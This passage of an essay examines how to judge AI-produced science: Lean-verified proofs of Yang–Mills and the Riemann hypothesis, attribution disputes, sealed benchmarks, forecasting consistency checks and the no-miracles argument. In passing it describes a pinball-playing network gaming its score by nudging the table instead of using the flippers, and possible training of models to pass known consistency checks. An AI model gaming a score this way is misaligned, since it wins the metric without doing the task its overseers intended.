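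Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No computer can do that for every program. Their argument applies to a method that must work for every possible text. People can still compare one paper with one piece of code, as the three of them did.

### Yang–Mills

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. "Existence" here means that the theory has a sound mathematical basis without approximations. Existence is half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the *mass gap*, requires a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles, and OpenAI's result does not cover it.

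OpenAI at first gave the 1,147-page prose proof and the code to a committee of five physicists, led by David Gross, instead of publishing them. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, quotes OpenAI's timetable, which says that the model produced the prose proof on 9 September and that the formalisation was finished on 16 October. He also reports that a group of mathematicians, formed to advise OpenAI on releasing results, called for the details to be released immediately.

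On 10 November, the committee declared itself satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Its members had checked that the code corresponded to the problem. Mint quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the prose proof. A computer can check a Lean proof, so they could judge the result correct without fully understanding the argument, provided that the code states the right problem.

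Woit thinks they had the wrong one. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official description of the problem by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. A compactness argument takes a series of ever finer approximations and shows that some of them must close in on a limit, but it may show little about what that limit is like. Woit says that OpenAI's proof is this kind of argument, and that the company's claim to have solved the existence part of the problem is therefore extremely misleading.

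The committee is well placed to know what the problem means, because Jaffe is a member. Witten, who wasn't on it, called the proof a "very important milestone". But the wording Woit quotes is plain, and nobody can rebut it by pointing to the Lean code, because the formal theorem can be true and important without being what the prize asks for.

The committee has since released the prose manuscript too, after what it called "a good deal of controversy" about the secrecy. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, also by Woit, describes its assessments of the other material in the manuscript as highly incomplete. OpenAI had advertised part of that material as a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the standard theory of particle physics. Woit objects that the construction contains no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. He is hostile to the manuscript, which he calls "slop", but physicists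 can now check his objection against the text. Even a perfect proof about a set of equations would not show that nature follows them.

### Riemann, and Navier–Stokes again

On 20 November, Alpöge released his claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks of work with Claude, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. The same day, he and Buckmaster posted a paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blowup without any outside force. The two results now differ greatly in status.

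The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was unusually secure because Alpöge and Claude could not choose a convenient version. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that had added the statement to Mathlib before the proof existed. Two separate tools confirmed that the statement of Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that dozens of people recompiled the code without finding an error.

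The remaining risk was a bug in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran several checkers, some written separately in other programming languages. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two came with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers ran on an export of the proof that contained no working code, in case the original files contained malicious code. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

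Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. This overlooks two other possible problems: Mathlib's statement could be subtly wrong, or the axioms could contradict each other. Both are very unlikely here, because the hypothesis is short to state once the zeta function is defined, and mathematicians have long studied equivalent axioms. Even before the certification, James Maynard, a Fields Medallist at Oxford, put the proof's chance of being correct at 98 or 99%.

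According to a log kept by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, all 175,187 files had passed by 22 November, but a repeat check of the full export with Lean's own kernel was still running (*Гипотеза Римана*, 2026). The same article says the result extends to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not automatically to wider classes.

The certification did not settle whether Clay would award the prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years in print, and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December, IBTimes Australia reported that the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge an award. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

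The argument is much less settled than the theorem. Alpöge wrote in a footnote that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense", and Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof. Rubinstein has circulated a draft explanation. (Early reports also gave the length of the written material as over 250,000 pages, a figure that Alpöge later apologised for as a joke.)

Alessandro Masullo had worked on the hypothesis for nearly 12 years without AI, and his rival proof, a draft of about 900 pages, became public within hours of Alpöge's announcement. According to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, considered the draft credible but incomplete, and criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof that he did not fully understand. Mathematicians know from Alpöge's proof that the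 theorem is true, but they are still trying to find out why. Masullo can explain his reasoning, though they have yet to establish whether it works. If it does, his proof may be more useful than Alpöge's, even though it came second.

The new Navier–Stokes claim has neither advantage yet. Hindustan Times reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge's 79-page paper depends on a file of numerical data that they have not released, so nobody outside the team can fully check the paper. They say in the paper that they will release the file later.

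### Is it new, and who produced it?

A result can also be correct and clearly explained but not new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that listed the problems as open, objected that "open" there meant only that he personally did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that were already in the published literature, and Weil deleted the post.

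The mathematics was fine, so a Lean check would have passed it. The mistake was to conclude that no solution existed because one well-informed person didn't know of any. GPT-5 had still done something useful, because a solution is hard to find when it is in an old paper under a different name. But Weil's post had presented this skill at searching as evidence of skill at proving.

The second case is harder to judge. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the discovery may be real and even new to the published literature, but Claude may have contributed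 less than the announcement suggested.

Bloom could correct the Erdős claim by pointing to published papers, but a literature search won't find what a researcher typed into a chat window. To find out what Claude contributed to the enzyme work, someone would have to see what the Copenhagen group told it and when, and whether that information could have reached the version Anthropic used.

Researchers can keep such records from the start. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes how the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt labelled every paragraph of a paper as written by a human or by AI and linked to the prompts and transcripts. These labels show who wrote the text but can miss other contributions, such as choosing the problem or rejecting bad answers. The Decoder doubts that such detailed labelling would remain practical once AI is an everyday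 tool.

Tao also complains, according to The Free Press Journal, that AI companies rarely disclose the approaches that failed. He objects mainly because failed approaches often lead to later breakthroughs. The failures also matter to anyone who wants to know how often a system succeeds.

### Sealed answers

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) deals with several of these difficulties at once. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research, which they had already solved without publishing the solutions. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released the key about a week later.

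The encryption hid the authors' answers from the models and stopped the authors from quietly changing them afterwards. Because there were exactly ten questions, everyone could see how many a system had failed to answer.

OpenAI tried the questions on an unreleased model and at first thought that six of its answers were probably correct. After outside experts examined them, it withdrew one. Even professional mathematicians at the company, with a week to look, had accepted a wrong proof. It is also unclear how much of the work the model did alone, since OpenAI said that people had chosen the best of several attempts on some questions.

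Sealing has other limits. It hides the mathematicians' own solutions, but someone else may have published something close. With only ten questions, a system that can solve half of all such questions would still get seven or more right about 17% of the time. Once the answers are public, the mathematicians need new questions.

### Domains without proofs

Anyone can check a forecast that a government will fall by March once the date has passed, even though no one can prove it in Lean. The forecaster can't see the answer in advance, and many such forecasts make a track record. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

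In this invented example, two forecasters answer the same four questions:

| Event | Happened? | Cautious forecast | Squared error | Bold forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| B | yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |
| C | no | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| D | no | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | about 0.13 | | 0.25 |

Both forecasters favored the correct answer on three questions out of four. The bold forecaster still scores no better than someone who says 50% every time, because the scoring penalizes being certain and wrong so heavily.

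The score also rewards honesty. If you think an event has probability *p* but report *q*, your expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is lowest when q = p. You can't expect to gain by sounding more confident than you are.

A good Brier score can come from easy questions, so it means little unless other forecasters have answered the same ones. The score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities, such as Claude's 0.05% forecast for a Riemann proof and a forecast of 0.5%. If the event happens, the first scores 0.999 and the second 0.990. If it doesn't, both score almost exactly zero. Although one forecast is ten times the other, it would take a very long record to show which was better. Nobody has such a record for rare disasters, where the difference may matter most.

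Waiting for events takes time, so researchers often test models on questions about the recent past, where leaked answers are again a problem. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that later information can reach a model in many ways, including through search results that are supposed to stop at an earlier date. A public record of forecasts made before the event avoids this problem, but it covers only questions that resolve clearly. A good record on elections is therefore weak support for a forecast about the year 2100, and it doesn't show what would have happened under a different policy.

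You can catch some errors without waiting for the outcome or knowing the subject. If a model gives a 70% chance that someone will break a world record by 2030 but a 60% chance by 2035, at least one of the figures is wrong, because breaking it by 2030 also means breaking it by 2035.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a method for testing systems whose answers people can't check directly. They look for a rule that any set of correct answers must obey, then search for answers that break it. They tried it on chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A strong chess engine gave conflicting evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 made forecasts of sporting records that moved in the wrong direction over time. A model acting as a judge granted one defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to his record.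 They found these mistakes without playing better chess than the engine, knowing the right bail decision or waiting to see the future records.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures how serious an inconsistency is by how much a trader could earn from it. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a party will win an election and a 60% chance that it won't. By those forecasts, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the party wins, and also for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader who sells the model both tickets at that price collects $1.20 and pays out $1, whatever happens. The researchers found that less consistent forecasters also tended to have worse Brier scores, so the check gives some early indication of accuracy.

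Consistency is only a partial indication of accuracy, because consistent answers can all be wrong. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high gives consistent readings. A forecaster who gives every event and its opposite a 50% chance passes the election test perfectly. Developers could also train a model to pass the known checks, which might make its answers more consistent but no more accurate. A failed check shows that at least one answer is wrong, but usually not which one. The figure for 2030 may be too high, or the one for 2035 too low.

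## Whether success shows insight

In 1846, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravity and irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict where an unseen planet would be. Astronomers in Berlin looked there and found Neptune close to the predicted spot. It is hard to believe that the theory could have led him to a planet if it were badly wrong about how planets affect each other.

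Philosophers call this line of thought the *no-miracles argument*. J. J. C. Smart and Hilary Putnam, who gave its best-known early statements, argued that the predictive success of science would be a miracle unless scientific theories were roughly true. The same reasoning is the strongest argument that a successful AI system has insight.

### The argument in probabilities

The simplest version is about a single theory. Let T mean that the theory is roughly true and S that its predictions succeed, and write P(S | T) for the probability of S if T holds. The argument has two premises:

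1. P(S | T) is high, because a roughly true theory will usually predict well.
2. P(S | not T) is low, because a false theory will rarely predict well.

It concludes that P(T | S) is high, so a successful theory is probably roughly true.

Colin Howson objected that this argument ignores the base rate, as did P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender. Suppose that a roughly true theory has a 0.9 probability of succeeding and a false one has a 0.1 probability, but only 10 theories in 1,000 are roughly true. Nine of those 10 succeed, and so do 99 of the 990 false ones. A successful theory then has only a 9 in 108 chance of being roughly true, or about 8%, even though both premises hold.

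Dawid and Hartmann (2017), in *The No Miracles Argument without the Base Rate Fallacy*, reply that Howson's objection applies to only one of two versions of the argument. The other version also uses the share of theories in a field that succeed. Scientists can observe that share, at least roughly, and it contains information about the base rate. Every successful theory is either roughly true or not, so

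P(S) = P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | not T) × (1 − P(T)).

Solving for the base rate gives

P(T) = (P(S) − P(S | not T)) / (P(S | T) − P(S | not T)).

If 90% of roughly true theories succeed, 10% of false ones do, and 30% of all theories in the field succeed, then the share of theories that are roughly true is (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. Out of 400 theories, 100 are roughly true and 90 of those succeed, while 30 of the 300 false ones succeed. So 90 of the 120 successful theories, or 75%, are roughly true. The argument from success to truth can therefore work even in a field where most theories fail.

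This calculation treats the theory as if it had been drawn at random from its field. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, argues that the base-rate objection fails because it depends on this assumption, which is unjustified here. *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy*, a 2022 conference abstract, argues instead that people generally commit the fallacy only when they have access to the base rate, which they don't have here. That may clear the argument of the fallacy, but without any idea of the base rate, we still can't say how probable the theory is.

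### From theories to AI systems

Some philosophers of science have extended the frequency version of the argument to AI systems. They claim only that the extended argument is as good as the original, not that it is sound. If they are right, someone who accepts the argument for physics should also accept it for AI, and someone who finds the conclusion about AI absurd has a new reason to doubt the argument for physics.

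The main change is that "accurate" replaces "true". A neural network contains no sentences that could be true or false, but it could still be accurate, as the drawing of a coastline on a map can be. The premises are now that a system will probably succeed if it accurately represents what it makes predictions about, and will probably fail if it doesn't.

A sceptic can object that a map represents a coast only because people made it for that purpose. The usual reply is that brain cells also represent things, although nobody intended them to. According to the leading theories in the philosophy of mind, brain cells represent things because of what causes their activity and what function that activity serves, and parts of a neural network could meet the same conditions.

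A network also contains nothing that looks like a theory, but predictions in physics don't come from a theory alone either. To predict Neptune's position, Le Verrier used both Newton's theory and the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the sun. The law suggested that the new planet would be about twice as far from the sun as Uranus, but Neptune is only a little over one and a half times as far. Since he succeeded with one badly wrong assumption, his success supports at most the overall accuracy of what he used. The same limit applies to inferring accuracy from a network's success.

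The main example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 competition, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. Boge reports in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024) that in two thirds of the test cases, its predictions matched the measured shapes to within the accuracy of the measurements.

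AlphaFold 2 first compares a protein's sequence with those of evolutionarily related proteins and estimates which parts lie close together. It then refines this estimate into a full structure. If its internal estimates of these distances were systematically wrong, it is hard to see how the final structures could be so accurate.

Training keeps whatever predicts well. This seems to be a simpler explanation of AlphaFold 2's success than accurate representation, but it only explains how DeepMind came to have a successful system. Something about the finished system must explain why it succeeds. Similarly, a locksmith may find the right key by trying a hundred, but that key opens the door because its shape fits the lock. According to the no-miracles argument, the system succeeds because it represents its subject accurately. But a bent piece of wire can also open some locks, so a system might succeed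 without accurate representation.

The second premise is about how often that happens. The next table varies only the chance that an inaccurate system succeeds. As before, accurate systems succeed 90% of the time and 30% of all systems succeed.

| Chance that an inaccurate system succeeds | Share of all systems that are accurate | Share of successful systems that are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
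| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

When the chance in the first column doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, a successful system goes from probably accurate to probably inaccurate, for two reasons. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 4.5, and the estimated base rate falls because the total number of successes is fixed and inaccurate systems now account for more of them.

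None of these figures is measured. The overall success rate depends on whether one counts the systems that researchers tried and quietly abandoned. The first column is even harder to estimate, because doing so requires systems that predict well and whose accuracy researchers can check in some other way.

### Good orbits and a nonsensical force

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) bases such a test on the history of astronomy. Kepler could predict the planets' positions from their elliptical orbits, but he couldn't explain why the orbits were ellipses. Newton explained this with a law of gravity that also applied to much else. The paper tests whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler could, had also arrived at Newton's law.

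They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next in ten million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. The model had 109 million adjustable parameters. On solar systems it had not seen, it scored above 0.9999 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect.

Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

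F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A model that predicted orbits by means of this law should need little further training to predict the forces. Vafa and colleagues gave the model the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

Then they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best matches a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of the model's predictions and got five different formulas. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance and the other mass. For comparison, they gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

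Whether this is a case of success without accurate representation depends on what the model was supposed to represent. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so each followed a fixed ellipse around its sun. A few positions are enough to determine an ellipse, so the model could predict the rest of the orbit without any information about force. It may have represented the ellipses accurately, as Kepler did.

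A defender of the no-miracles argument can therefore say that the model was accurate about its target, the positions of the planets. This saves the second premise, but being accurate about positions then means little more than predicting them well. People who credit a system with insight usually mean that it has found what explains the things it predicts. If that is the target, the model predicted well without being accurate about its target.

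The comparison program also had an easier task, since it received the masses and velocities directly. Its success shows that the search can find Newton's law in good predictions, but not that the extra training would have brought out everything useful inside the transformer.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general-purpose models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from each of five solar systems, along with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing numbers without saying that they were forces. Most of the answers were poor. But any of these models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so the test shows that they failed to apply the law, not that they had never learned it. All three are now old, and newer models may do better.

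Vafa and colleagues got more favourable results with the board game Othello. Networks trained only on lists of moves chose a legal next move at least 99% of the time. When they trained one further to reproduce the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed the same legal moves as the real one, so the network had kept the information its original task required. Some of this information also helped with a new task, saying which colour had more pieces. A transformer first trained on lists of moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

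### Clever Hans and his opposite

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin named Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans was watching for small, unintended movements that people made when he reached the right number, which took a rare skill at reading people but no arithmetic.

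In machine learning, a *shortcut* is a feature that leads to the right answer in training and in the usual tests, but not in other cases that matter. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* mentions a program that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The program would do well on any test that also usually showed wolves in snow, so a larger test of that kind would not reveal the problem.

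Boge describes a network that beat human players at a pinball video game. It moved the ball near a high-scoring switch and then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch forever, without using the flippers. A real pinball machine would have ended the game for tilting. The network's score was superhuman, but it was not evidence of skill with the flippers.

Boge also considers the reverse case, which he calls the *Actually Smart Hans Problem*. A network may succeed by using real, general features that people have no concept for. It would look much like a network using a clever trick, since nobody could say how it got its answers.

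He supports this with a network called SciNet, which learned to predict the motion of a pendulum. The network had to compress its observations into three internal units before predicting. One unit came to track how quickly friction slows the swing and another tracked the strength of the force that pulls the pendulum back, while the third did almost nothing. Physicists use the same two quantities, though nobody had supplied them to the network.

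The researchers recognised the two quantities because they already knew which ones to compare with the units' activity. If SciNet had found a quantity that physics lacks, they would have seen a unit whose activity matched nothing on their list. In Boge's examples, people already had the concepts, so his reverse case remains hypothetical. The possibility still undermines the inference that a network must be using a trick because nobody can see how it performs the task.

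Even a network of this kind might have less insight than it seems to. Boge thinks that present networks have only *functional concept proxies*, internal structures that function as concepts within a task but lack a concept's connections to other concepts. A network might track a particle's mass and use it to sort data without having any concept of a particle.

Removing the suspected cue, as Pfungst did, can help separate the two cases. If the score stays high across many such changes, a shortcut becomes less likely, even if nobody can yet name the feature the system uses.

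### What scientists can learn from an opaque model

Scientists want to know whether they can gain insight from a system, as well as whether the system has any. A staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit wrote in 2020 that DeepMind's first AlphaFold "hasn't directly increased our understanding of how protein sequence relates to structure", although it had improved the predictions.

Sullivan thinks the main obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it models. She considers this a bigger problem than the opacity of such systems, whose millions of parameters nobody can follow.

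She starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he could run with coins on a checkerboard. Two kinds of coin stand for two groups of people. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. People can learn from a computer version of the model that mild preferences can produce segregation, even if they don't know how the program works inside. But to explain why an actual city is segregated, researchers need evidence that its residents move because of such preferences. Without that evidence, the model shows only how segregation could have come about.

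Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- The first identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer, so she thinks that the network can help them to understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- The second, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did badly on one type of diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups, which suggests that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.
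- The third guessed sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Shown five pictures of each of two people, one gay and one straight, it picked correctly 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also picked up grooming and the way people pose for such pictures, which reveal little about hormones.

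Since the three networks are equally opaque but give very different amounts of understanding, Sullivan concludes that opacity does not explain the difference.

Critics accept that the link matters but deny that opacity is harmless. Three plants that get equally little water may grow to different heights because their soils differ, but this doesn't show that they had enough water. Critics also argue that opacity and doubts about the link are hard to separate, because looking inside a model is sometimes how people find out about the link. In a well-known medical example, a model learned from hospital data that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed someone. Researchers caught the problem because they could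 read what the model had learned.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as understanding. Sullivan is clearly right that researchers needn't know how a network works if understanding only requires that the network point them to a pattern worth studying. Her critics have the better case if understanding requires explaining why something happened.

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart says that the stronger kind, understanding why something happened, requires a person to have an explanation that is at least roughly correct. The person must also accept the explanation, be justified in accepting it, and be able to reason with it.

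Suppose a network correctly predicts tomorrow's temperature from today's weather. Its prediction amounts to the conclusion of an argument with two premises, the first giving today's values and the second saying that the network's function turns today's values into tomorrow's. As it stands, the argument explains nothing, because the second premise mentions no law, cause or mechanism. The function may contain one, but the scientists who trained the network typically can't tell, so they can't accept it or reason with it. By contrast, a conventional weather simulation uses the Navier–Stokes equations, and its programmers know this because they put the equations there.

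Beisbart considers an apparent exception, in which researchers did recover Newton's law of gravity from a network. They had built the network around forces between pairs of bodies and assumed Newton's second and third laws of motion, so he describes the result as "explanation in, explanation out". Recovering the law was still an achievement, because it was not among the assumptions. But this success gives little reason to expect the same from an ordinary network, and the model that Vafa and colleagues trained without these assumptions did not yield the law.

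Beisbart concludes that training a network and reading off its predictions does not by itself give scientists an understanding of what it predicts, but that they can use the network in a longer investigation that ends in an explanation. This is compatible with most of what Sullivan says about her examples. It also means that a network could contain a correct explanation for years without anyone knowing.

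### Same answers, different workings

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an hour's conversation as well as any person. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block thought this machine would be about as intelligent as a toaster.

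Chess has a real machine of this kind. Endgame tables list the result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, except where castling is still possible, and a program can use them to play these endings perfectly. A player who wants to know whether an ending is won should trust the table over any grandmaster. But the program only looks up its moves. If the rules changed so that knights moved differently, a grandmaster could adapt some of what she knew about endings, while the table would have to be recomputed.

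Two systems can be equally useful and work in completely different ways. A system's answers alone therefore don't show that it has insight, since the same answers could have come from a list.

Block's machine could never exist, however. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of those strings are nonsense, but even the sensible hour-long conversations would fill far more storage than anyone could build. A real system that does well on a huge range of new questions must exploit some regularity in them, and this is the best reason to think that it does more than look things up. That regularity may still be superficial, like the snow behind wolves in photographs.

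Networks can memorise a surprising amount. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels in collections of images, so that nothing connected a picture with its label. Networks trained on these collections still learned to give the shuffled label for nearly every training image, but they did badly on new images. A high score on the training images therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned a real pattern.

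A system's outputs are even weaker evidence about whether it is conscious. If an injured crab protects its wound, that is some evidence that it feels pain, partly because the crab can't have learned the behavior from written descriptions of pain. A language model has learned from enormous amounts of human writing about pain, so it can describe a toothache convincingly whether or not it feels anything, and its description is little evidence either way.

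People look for signs of feeling that they know from humans and other animals, but a system that has learned to reproduce human behaviour can show those signs for that reason alone, even if it isn't trying to fool anyone. Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the *gaming problem*. It also affects denials, because developers can train a model to say that it has no feelings whether or not it has any. What a language model says about whether it is conscious is therefore weak evidence, though this doesn't show that it lacks consciousness.

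A model's clear explanation of why the planets move in ellipses may come from a grasp of gravity, or from the many textbooks that explain it in almost the same words. Its answers to questions that no textbook covers are better evidence of insight.

### What better evidence looks like

Someone who has only memorised a recipe will bake bread as good as that of someone who knows why it rises, until the kitchen is cold or the salt is doubled. The person who knows why can make a good guess about what will happen then. The best behavioural evidence of insight comes from new tasks, such as the force test, that look different from the old ones but have the same underlying explanation.

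General-purpose systems have done much better on some tests of transfer. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that it can learn rules and use them in new situations. They are less informative about whether it understands, say, why a protein folds as it does. A better test of that would be to change the protein or the conditions in a way the training data did not cover and see whether the predictions change as they should.

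Researchers can also study a network's internals through *interpretability* work, which tries to find out what the parts of a network represent and how the network uses them. SciNet's two units are a simple finding of this kind, but a match between a unit and a physical quantity isn't enough to show that the network uses that quantity. Vafa and colleagues point out that information can be readable from a network's internal activity without the network using it.

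Taking the information away is a more convincing test. Boge describes an experiment in which physicists trained a network to pick out signs of a new particle in simulated data. When they adjusted the data so that the particle's mass no longer distinguished those signs from the background, the network did no better than chance. In a second simulation, its performance fell but stayed above chance until they also removed information about the angles at which other particles flew off. The network had received neither quantity directly and had to work out both from simpler measurements, so its success depended on information that physicists consider important.

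Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer, need more caution. A map might show that the network identified a wolf by the snow behind it. But Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods produced much the same map even after the researchers scrambled the network's parameters, so those maps reveal little about what the network learned. Even a good map covers only one image, so maps for a thousand wolves may look fine and still miss an important failure.

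People can sometimes learn something new from a system and then use it without the system's help, which is a different kind of evidence. In work published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to ideas about how to play. They kept the ideas that a weaker version could learn from examples and that were not already typical of human games.

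Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied the moves that AlphaZero chose, and tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

With only four players, all of them would improve one time in 16 even if the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse. Practice with unusual positions may also have helped, whatever ideas the positions illustrated. Still, the players had spent their lives on chess, and the new positions required them to apply an idea, not to remember a move.

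Teaching people something doesn't by itself show that the teacher understands it. Grandmasters have learned a lot about endings from endgame tables, which contain only results. The AlphaZero study is better evidence of understanding, because the researchers first found the ideas in the program's internal activity and then used them to choose the positions.

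## When a system's word is a reason to believe

A chess player can trust an endgame table if she knows that it covers her position and was computed correctly. She doesn't have to believe it has any insight. Most sources are harder to judge, because they are usually right but nobody can list the exceptions. Someone who consults one has to decide how much weight to give its answer against what she already thinks, and whether it might mislead her.

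### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Under Jäger's definition, a source is an epistemic authority for you only if you correctly believe that it is able and prepared to help. So a brilliant doctor whom you take for a crank is not an authority for you, although you would be better off if she were. In what Lange calls objectivist accounts, authority depends only on how good the source actually is. Subjectivist accounts base it on how good people think the source is, so a charlatan with devoted followers qualifies.

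Expertise has an absolute threshold, whereas authority is relative to a person, so a source can have either without the other. A villager who knows which well is safe is an authority for a visitor, but not an expert if everyone else in the village knows it too. Two equally good cardiologists are both experts, but neither is an authority for the other. Whether a program that reads chest scans is an authority therefore depends on who is asking, and it might be one for a patient but not for her radiologist.

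Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority for anyone. On Alvin Goldman's account, an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgements, which probably excludes present systems. Rico Hauswald requires only that the source be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, and concludes that some AI systems qualify. Lange agrees with Hauswald. He finds it so plausible that AI systems already serve as authorities that he rejects any account requiring beliefs. Those who accept Goldman's account can reply that the systems only seem to serve as authorities.

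Lange also points out that AI systems, like human authorities, are hard for outsiders to follow. This is a weak reason to count them as authorities, because astrologers are hard to follow too. His better reason is that some systems make fewer errors than the people who use them.

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that no AI system can have genuine expertise, because these systems lack the intellectual abilities and the relation to understanding that expertise requires. But they think a person who successfully makes a system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority.

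A customs officer and a sniffer dog are a fair example of a hybrid, since the dog detects the drugs and the officer knows what its behaviour means. Even if AI systems have no expertise, their answers can be good reasons to believe something, as a calculator's are.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue more narrowly that as long as medicine seeks causes, AI should be one of the doctor's tools and be subject to the authority of medical practice. Medical AI offers statistically accurate correlations, but doctors want to know causes.

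The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk shows the danger of relying on a correlation alone. However, Jäger's definition is relative to a goal, and not every medical goal requires knowing a cause. If a doctor wants to know whether a scan shows a tumour, a sufficiently reliable correlation is enough. Researchers can also run a randomised trial in which some doctors follow a program and others don't. If patients do better in the first group, the trial provides causal evidence that following the program helps, even if nobody knows how it works. Doctors likewise used some anaesthetics for decades knowing that they worked but not how.

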